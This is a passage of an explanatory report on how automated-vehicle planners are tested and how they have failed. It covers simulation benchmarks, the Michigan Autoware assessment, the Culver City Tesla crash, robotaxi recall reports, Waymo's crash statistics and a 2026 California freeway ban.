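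*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that some traffic models that reproduced recordings more accurately had more collisions when the automated vehicle departed from its recorded path. Models trained only on recordings had few training examples of how to respond to a vehicle that drives differently.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planners in eight kinds of traffic, including replay, IDM and aggressive, normal and cautious versions of a learned driver. One planner was trained by self-play, in which copies of the same program control all the vehicles. It caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM vehicles, and further training did not steadily reduce that rate.

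This planner had learned to respond to one kind of driver, much as a search for a safe path can depend on the other vehicles making one set of moves. In 1,000 scenes with many interactions, it scored 59 among copies of itself, 45 in IDM traffic and 37 in replayed traffic. The simulation did not include traffic lights or stop signs, so these scores don't measure how it would behave at junctions with them.

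### Finding the hardest fair case

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to look for faults in four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. It divides driving into following a road, joining a road or lane where other vehicles have priority, and crossing a junction. Joining a lane includes merging and changing lanes.

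The researchers' critical cases involve the ego vehicle, a vehicle approaching the point where the two routes meet, and a vehicle ahead beyond that point. They calculate positions and speeds at which the ego vehicle can only just proceed safely. If the gap were slightly smaller, it would have to wait. A safe response exists in every case, so a collision reveals a fault in the autopilot.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction and must travel 16 metres to clear it. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², this takes √(2 × 16 / 2) = 4 seconds, so a car approaching at 15 m/s must be at least 60 metres away. If the autopilot wrongly assumes an acceleration of 3 m/s², it calculates 3.3 seconds and accepts a gap of 49 metres. The ego vehicle is then still in the junction when the other car arrives, unless that car brakes. The ego vehicle must also have enough room to clear the junction and stop behind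 the vehicle on the far side.

The tests found accidents, traffic violations and software failures in these autopilots. Most accidents happened when an autopilot switched from approaching cautiously to crossing or merging and overestimated what the vehicle could do. Some autopilots also assumed unrealistic acceleration and braking, or waited when they could have gone. Random simulation would rarely have found these faults, because many appeared only at particular combinations of position and speed.

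The method reduces the number of tests by assuming an autopilot that handles the most critical case will also handle easier ones. That is reasonable for a well-designed autopilot, but a software fault can occur in an easy case and not in a hard one. The method also assumes that other vehicles obey the traffic rules, so it doesn't test what happens when a driver fails to give way.

### The Michigan cut-in test

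In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan published a two-part assessment that combines chosen scenarios with continuous traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) gives the results for Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware. The researchers had described an earlier version of the method in May 2025.

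The first test resembles a driving exam covering 14 skills. For the cut-in cases, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and described each one by the gap and the difference in speed when the other car began to move sideways. They used these two numbers to calculate how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake when someone cuts in.

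| Grade | Braking needed | Used in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | No |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Yes |
| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Yes |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Yes |
| Infeasible | More than 7.06 m/s² | No |

In the recordings, about 10% of drivers braked harder than 1.96 m/s² and about 1% harder than 4.41 m/s². The upper limit of 7.06 m/s² represents the grip of tyres on a dry road.

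The researchers selected 36 cases, with more from the high-risk range, and ran each three times. They assumed that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones, over a range that narrows as risk increases. From this they calculated 95% confidence that the vehicle has the skill. That figure depends on the assumption, because the calculation for cut-ins treats the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case as zero.

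Autoware had no collisions in the 108 runs. It started braking the instant the other car began to move over in 98 runs, and within 0.1 seconds in the rest. It could react this quickly because the simulator gave it the exact positions of all vehicles, bypassing its cameras and other sensors. In the most urgent run, the ego vehicle would have drawn level with the other car in 0.32 seconds if neither had changed speed. With the 0.82-second response time calculated earlier, its brakes would have acted too late to prevent that.

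Autoware braked at about 2 m/s² in every run. This was usually more than it needed, and the researchers rated its response as overcautious in 81% of runs. The runs were also less demanding than their grades suggest. At least 70 had a medium or high grade, but when the researchers recalculated the braking needed from the actual drives, only two required more than 2 m/s². The result for one of those, 4.88 m/s², must have been an overestimate, because Autoware avoided a collision with its usual gentle braking. The test therefore provides little evidence about emergency braking.

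The other car also kept a constant speed. Suppose it had cut in 2 metres ahead, with both vehicles at Autoware's usual speed of 8.3 m/s, and then braked at 8 m/s². It would have stopped in 4.3 metres, leaving the ego vehicle 6.3 metres to stop. Even with an instant response, the ego vehicle would have had to brake at 8.3² / (2 × 6.3) = 5.5 m/s², more than twice as hard as it did in any run.

### The other skills

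Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. A single collision was enough to fail one.

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Following a lead vehicle | 40 | 0% |
| Car in the next lane drifts over the marking | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian at a marked crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light turns yellow | 40 | 0% |
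| Ego vehicle turns left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Another car turns right in front | 72 | 2.8% |
| Ego vehicle enters a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Ego vehicle turns right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Another car turns left across the ego vehicle's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a marked crossing | 33 | 78.8% |

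The researchers left out trivial cases and favoured difficult ones, so these percentages are not crash rates for ordinary driving. The tests did expose specific weaknesses, however. Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs in which an oncoming car entered its lane.

A planner can also pass a scenario by a narrow margin. When a car in the next lane drifted over the marking, Autoware had no collisions, but in 31 of 108 runs the front of the Autoware car passed the rear of the other car, so the two were partly side by side.

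None of the 14 situations was a cut-out. In the car-following test, the lead vehicle accelerated, drove at a steady speed and stopped in its lane. Autoware stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind it while cruising, which would leave plenty of room in many cut-outs.

### Estimating a crash rate from adversarial traffic

For the second test, Liu and colleagues simulated whole journeys on a route through Mcity, the university's test site, with junctions, roundabouts and a main road. The simulated drivers usually behaved like those in recordings, but occasionally one briefly overlooked a nearby vehicle, which could lead to a dangerous cut-in or a failure to give way. The researchers adjusted how often these errors happened until the mix of crashes resembled local statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data. Because of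 the tuning, this close match is not independent evidence that the simulation is realistic.

At this rate, a simulator would spend almost all its time on uneventful driving. The researchers therefore used importance sampling: they made dangerous moves more common and corrected for this afterwards. At each step, the program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make each possible move by the estimated probability that the move would lead to a collision. It then makes the moves with the highest products more frequent for that vehicle, while the others drive normally.

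Each simulated drive receives a weight equal to its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. If *P* gives the normal probability of a move *u*<sub>*k*</sub> in situation *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, and *q* gives the altered one, the weight of a drive is

*W* = ∏<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*u*<sub>*k*</sub> | *s*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *q*(*u*<sub>*k*</sub> | *s*<sub>*k*</sub>).

The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights of all drives that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of drives.

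Suppose a neighbouring driver makes a dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 encounters, and the ego vehicle crashes in 20% of those cut-ins. The true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 encounters. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in half of all encounters, 1,000 encounters produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002. This matches the true probability and requires far fewer encounters than simulating cut-ins at their real rate.

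The method works only if every move that could cause a crash still has some chance of happening. It also depends on a good guess about which moves are dangerous. This guess comes from a model of a human driver used in place of the ego vehicle. If Autoware fails in a situation that a human would handle easily, the simulator may rarely sample that situation. The estimate is still correct on average, but it may vary a lot between experiments.

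After about 3,500 drives, the estimated crash rate for Autoware was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The exact ratio is uncertain because the simulation counted impacts at less than 5 mph, which drivers may not always report. But the estimate also leaves out any crashes that faulty perception would cause, since Autoware again received exact positions.

### Faults that only traffic revealed

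When another vehicle edged slightly into Autoware's path in a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a way around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a set of separate test cases could easily have missed it, even if it included similar positions. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

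Other crashes happened because Autoware relied on its right of way. If a vehicle approached a roundabout without slowing down, Autoware did not respond until that vehicle was in its path. A planner verified on the assumption that other vehicles obey traffic law could fail in the same way.

Autoware made the opposite mistake at a traffic light. It had a green light to turn left, but it stopped in the junction because it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red light. It calculated this as if the car would keep its current speed. A collision was unlikely, and the stop blocked the traffic behind.

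### On the test track

Liu and colleagues also tried their methods with real vehicles on the Mcity test track. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software faced two situations, five times each: a car turning left across its path and a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car and pedestrian were a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, to limit damage in a collision. The Tesla used its own sensors and passed all ten runs. Even if these runs had been a random sample, ten passes would only rule out a failure rate above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The track test did not include a cut-in.

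A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove the route from the simulation. As in the BMW experiments described earlier, the other moving vehicles were virtual and the software received their positions directly, so the tests don't show whether Autoware would have detected a real car in time. Over several laps, the researchers saw crashes similar to those in simulation, which shows that Autoware's decisions also lead to such crashes when a real vehicle carries them out. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

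### Verified planners among drivers who break the rules

Researchers can test a verified planner's guarantee directly by putting the planner in traffic that violates its assumptions, as Pek, Zahn and Althoff did with the random lane changes described earlier. Roughly 20 million cases became unsafe, and none ended in a collision. At 95% confidence, this rules out a collision rate above about one in 6.7 million unsafe cases for random misbehaviour of that kind.

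By contrast, in the harsher cut-ins that Talluri and colleagues simulated, an ego vehicle following RSS crashed in about one run in ten at high speeds. Neither study estimated how often real drivers make these moves, so neither gives a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

Importance sampling could estimate a verified planner's crash rate. A simulator could choose the moves by other vehicles that are most likely to make the planner crash, then weight each crash by how often human drivers make those moves. The simulated drivers at Mcity sometimes overlook another vehicle, so they already break the assumption of lawful driving. Running a verified planner among them would give an estimate of its total crash rate, including crashes that would be someone else's fault under its guarantee.

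## What have crashes and driving records on public roads shown?

Crash reports and fleet records describe real drivers, so they don't depend on a simulator's model of how people drive. But they can't test a proof directly, because no published proof covers everything automated vehicles do on the road. A crash can still show which assumption about other traffic was wrong, and a proof that relied on the same assumption would not have applied to that situation.

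### The Culver City crash

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a fire engine stood diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with its emergency lights flashing. A 2014 Tesla Model S was approaching in that lane behind a large SUV or pickup truck. The Tesla's driver had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering but requires the driver to supervise it. The lead vehicle moved right to go around the fire engine, but the Tesla stayed in the lane and hit it. Nobody was hurt.

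In *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last 15 seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Traffic ahead | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | A lead vehicle 9 to 14 m ahead | Rises from 9 to 18 mph |
| 7 to 4 s | Another lead vehicle, with the gap shrinking from 45 to 33 m | 21 mph |
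| 4 to 3 s | The lead vehicle changes lanes | 21 mph |
| 3 to 0.49 s | No vehicle detected | Rises from 21 to about 29 mph |
| 0.49 s | Stationary object detected, collision warning sounds | About 29 mph |
| 0 s | Impact | 30.9 mph |

The Tesla had enough room to stop. If it accelerated evenly, it was about 35 metres from the fire engine three seconds before impact, travelling at 9.4 m/s (21 mph). With the 0.82-second response time calculated earlier and braking of 6 m/s², it would have stopped in 15 metres. Even two seconds before impact, it would have needed only 19 of the remaining 25 metres. The Tesla crashed because its system detected the obstacle too late, whereas the ego vehicle in the earlier cut-out calculation crashed because it was following too closely.

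When the warning sounded, about 6.6 metres remained. Braking at 8 m/s² from that instant would still have ended in an impact at about 8 m/s (18 mph).

The cruise control made the crash worse. Once the lead vehicle had left the lane, the program accelerated towards the driver's set speed of 80 mph, as it would on an empty road. Accelerating from 21 to 31 mph more than doubled the energy of the impact.

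Automatic emergency braking did not activate. According to Tesla, the radar and the camera must both identify a threat before the car brakes, and an unusual vehicle shape can delay this. Investigators had no camera data, so they could not determine what the camera had detected.

The driver noticed the lead vehicle change lanes but never saw the fire engine. The driver had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and told a police officer that the radio had been a distraction. The system detected no hands on the steering wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash. It gave no warning because it allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel in slow traffic on a divided highway. A later version allowed two minutes. The driver also told investigators that they especially liked using Autopilot in carpool lanes because other cars don't usually change lanes there.

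The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which let the driver stop paying attention, and the driver's disregard of Tesla's instructions. The brief describes the late detection and the acceleration, but the probable cause includes neither. The driver is responsible for noticing what this kind of system misses, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driverless car has no driver to notice what the system misses, so the same late detection would be enough to cause a crash.

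### Cut-outs in tests of driver assistance

Other manufacturers' systems had similar difficulties. In 2018 Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, ran preliminary tests of adaptive cruise control in ten models. Cut-outs were among the most challenging cases, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine. The NTSB notes that several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles, which are difficult for emergency braking even without a cut-out. A program that braked for every stationary radar echo would also brake for signs and bridges, so the system needs time to identify the object, and a cut-out leaves less time to do this.

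Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph, though in Culver City the failure began at 21 mph. Tesla says its cars since 2016, which have more cameras and better automatic braking, can handle cut-outs better.

Investigators paid more attention to the supervising driver than to the sensors. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had already concluded that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six manufacturers for better ways to detect inattention, and all except Tesla had replied by the time of the Culver City brief in August 2019. Tesla told Consumer Reports (2019) that it had since changed the timing of its warnings. Jake Fisher, who ran the magazine's car tests, said checking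 for a hand on the wheel wasn't enough. General Motors' system used a camera to check that the driver was looking at the road.

Better monitoring would make the driver more likely to see the stationary vehicle in time, but it would not improve the car's own response to a cut-out.

### Wrong forecasts and recalls

Driverless cars have also crashed because their software wrongly predicted how another vehicle would move. Several companies have described such crashes in recall reports, the notices of safety defects that manufacturers file with the US road safety regulator.

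On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out from a stop in San Francisco into the lane of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software initially detected both sections, but the rear one hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. The bus then slowed down, while the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Two days later, Cruise updated the software in all its vehicles.

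This was a cut-in followed by braking. The car hit a part of the bus that its sensors could detect, but the software predicted that part's movement from the section they could no longer detect. A check against occupancy sets would have accounted for the possibility of the whole bus braking, because any lawful driver may brake.

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

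Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the crashes to an incorrect forecast of the towed vehicle's motion but doesn't specify which movement the software expected. The pickup stayed at an angle, so any forecast that assumed it would line up behind the tow truck was wrong. A forecast that assumes vehicles travel in the direction they point would also fail. SPOT's circle of possible positions avoids that second assumption because it starts from the measured velocity rather than the direction the vehicle faces. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the crashes and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

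The second collision also shows that failures across a fleet are not independent. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they approach the same odd obstacle, whereas one human driver may misjudge it and another may not.

An empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 because the car's driver was more cautious than the robotaxi's software had predicted. The car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The software predicted that the car would continue, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right, according to Carrier Management (2025). But the car stopped to give way. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls the error an "inaccurately confident prediction" and says that the problem could occur only above 40 mph.

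Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it allowed its vehicles back into areas where they would stay below 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated the software in all the affected vehicles, and operations resumed everywhere. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

The robotaxi's evasive path was safe only if the other driver kept going, so it resembles the safe path found by a search that can choose everyone's moves. A safe strategy would also have had to work if the other car stopped. Planning only for the other driver's most aggressive movement would not have been enough, because the danger here came from the driver stopping to yield.

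Forecasts that assume drivers will follow traffic rules can also be wrong. In a 2022 recall report, Cruise describes a speeding vehicle in a right-turn lane. The software predicted from the lane that the vehicle would turn right, and the Cruise car stopped to let it through. Cruise defended the forecast as reasonable and said its car had taken the less serious of two risks.

In each case, the company updated its software to handle the situation that had caused the crash. An occupancy set that includes both braking and continuing would have covered the bus and the car in the driveway without any special knowledge of either, but such sets usually make driving more cautious.

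Recall reports can't show how often forecasts fail. If a forecast is wrong but the other driver brakes in time, there may be no crash to investigate. The reports also come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in describing each fault as rare.

### Waymo's crash record

Fleet statistics measure how often crashes happen but contain much less information about their causes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury (about 180 instead of about 1,020) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

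The reduction varied by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of one vehicle hits rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Lateral contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Vehicles meet at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Lane changes are a common cause of lateral crashes, so the second row is the closest available measure of lane-change crashes. It is not a count of failed cut-ins, because if a car cuts in and brakes, and the car behind runs into it, the crash is front-to-rear. Front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers.

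A fair comparison with human drivers is difficult because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies with automated vehicles must file with the regulator, which must include even alleged injuries. For human drivers, it uses police reports and official mileage estimates from the same areas, excluding freeways. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

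The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so counting crashes for human drivers would make them look about twice as safe as they are.

These adjustments have a large effect. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, used a human rate of only 1.27 in its independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). That study made no correction for unreported crashes, included the whole urban area around the city, and covered a different period, from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco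 was still 76% lower than the human rate in this study, compared with 90% lower in Waymo's own analysis.

### Hitting another car and being hit

To account for the difference in reporting, the IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, including doubtful cases. Their judgements were subjective, and many descriptions lacked detail.

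The study also separates rear-end crashes between two vehicles by which vehicle hit the other.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% (−98% to −63%) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% (−65% to +3%) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | −77% (−88% to −55%) |
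| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−75% to −60%) |

Waymo's cars very rarely hit the vehicle ahead. The evidence that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often is weaker, because the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no difference. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found a slight increase in these crashes in Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog.

One would expect this pattern from a car that keeps a safe distance, because it can control the gap in front but the driver behind controls the gap at the back. The figures don't show that Waymo's cars follow RSS or any other proved rule. A planner that satisfies the RSS rule against hitting the vehicle ahead would fit the pattern, but a careful planner with no formal verification could produce the same figures.

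The statistics do not show how often an automated car's braking contributes to a crash behind it. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 28 were stationary before the crash, but some may have stopped abruptly. Waymo's own analysis also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one where a Waymo car brakes needlessly and the two cars behind it collide only with each other. Police data on human drivers have the same gap.

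Part of the reduction in injuries arose because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and empty cars don't explain that reduction because airbags inflate even when nobody is inside.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. Teoh and colleagues warn that this alone doesn't make them safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The results may not apply to other companies or new cities. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

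A low crash rate doesn't show that a proof's assumptions hold on the road, because the rate also depends on how often a failed assumption leads to a crash. Suppose an assumption about other drivers fails once every 10,000 miles, and one failure in 1,000 ends in a crash. Over 271 million miles, the assumption would fail about 27,000 times but cause only about 27 crashes. The fleet could have an excellent record even though the proof often didn't apply, because other drivers braked or the dangerous space happened to be empty. To test the assumptions, a company would have to record every time another vehicle did something outside the traffic model, including when no crash followed.

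### The freeway ban

Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them for a separate analysis. The crash record therefore provides little evidence about cut-ins and cut-outs at freeway speeds, where stopping distances are longest.

Waymo's freeway driving stopped altogether in November 2026. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May, but the problem continued despite Waymo's corrective steps.

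Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on other streets. This was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

If none of these incidents involved a collision, they would not have raised Waymo's crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

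In the construction zones, the problem is an assumption about the road rather than about other drivers. A planner may find a collision-free path through a closed lane if nobody is standing there at the time, but workers and machines can enter that lane in ways that a model of ordinary motorway traffic doesn't include.

Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video of another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass a highway patrol traffic break on Highway 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back everyone behind it. A program that checks only for collisions would treat the patrol car as a lead vehicle that keeps changing lanes, and may classify the space it leaves on one side as a chance to overtake. Overtaking would be wrong even with a correct proof that it would cause no collision, because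 the patrol car's lane changes are a signal to stay behind.

The California ban will remain until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.
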